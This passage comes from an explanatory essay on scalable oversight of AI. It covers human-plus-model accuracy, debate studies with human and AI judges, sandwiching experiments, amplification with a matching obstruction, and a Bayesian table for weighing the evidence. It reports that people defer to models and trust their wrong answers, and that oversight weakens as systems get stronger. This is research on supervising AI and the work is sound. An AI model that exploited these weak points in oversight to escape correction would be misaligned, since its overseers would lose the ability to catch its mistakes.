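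With this strategy, the pair can outscore either partner alone without any real oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 per cent of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 55 per cent. If the person instead takes the model's answers on the rest, and the model gets 65 per cent right on every kind of question, the pair will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 79 per cent. On questions too hard for the person to know any of the answers, the pair does only as well as the model, and the person catches none of its mistakes.

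Recchia and colleagues then used harder questions. The model alone got 75 per cent right, but people who could talk to it got only 69 per cent. In a larger experiment on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, participants checked the model's answers online. They became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. Giving participants a list of research questions written by the model did not help overall.

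Debate did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), a study in which non-experts judged which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. The participants were chosen so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Conversation with a single AI adviser, assigned to defend one of the statements, didn't help. The improvement is evidence for debate, but guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though that fall may be chance.

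On many tasks, experts are losing the lead over AI that sandwiching experiments depend on. In the biology study, novices with AI help beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the AI systems often did better alone than with the novices, so the novices' success doesn't show that they could supervise the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, and that combining human and AI judgements added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's score.

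*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games, in which success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger. The decline might continue to zero or level off, and more time might reverse it. There is also no public record of real use to learn from. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

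### A method and a matching obstruction

Christiano hoped for a result that would avoid most of these problems: an amplification method with a matching obstruction. A chess bishop offers a simple analogy. On an empty board, it can reach any square of its own colour in at most two moves, but it can never reach the other colour. These facts establish exactly where it can go without anyone having to watch it move. For a group of reasoners, the equivalent would be a method that provably reaches every policy below some boundary, and a proof that it can't cross that boundary. People would then only have to decide whether any relevant task lies beyond it.

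Nobody has such a pair for a realistic group, so a reasonable person has to rely on partial evidence. She should weigh each result by how much more likely it would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Suppose she starts out 50 per cent confident that some way of combining ordinary people can do every relevant task. The probabilities below are rough judgements.

| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | New confidence in the claim |
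|---|---|---|---|
| A group fails at a hard task in a week | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| Non-experts with AI help match experts on one test | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| A weak model needs a constant multiple of a strong model's computation, even on tasks 1,000 times longer | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Someone proves that one amplification method can never do a relevant task | 30% | 50% | 38% |

The first two results barely matter, because both are about as likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. Repeating them helps little if the same explanation, such as lack of time or deference to the AI, could explain every result. The third would be much stronger evidence, though it concerns AI models and people might behave differently. The proof in the last row would settle the question for one method, but her confidence in the general claim should fall only moderately, because another way of dividing the work might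 still succeed.
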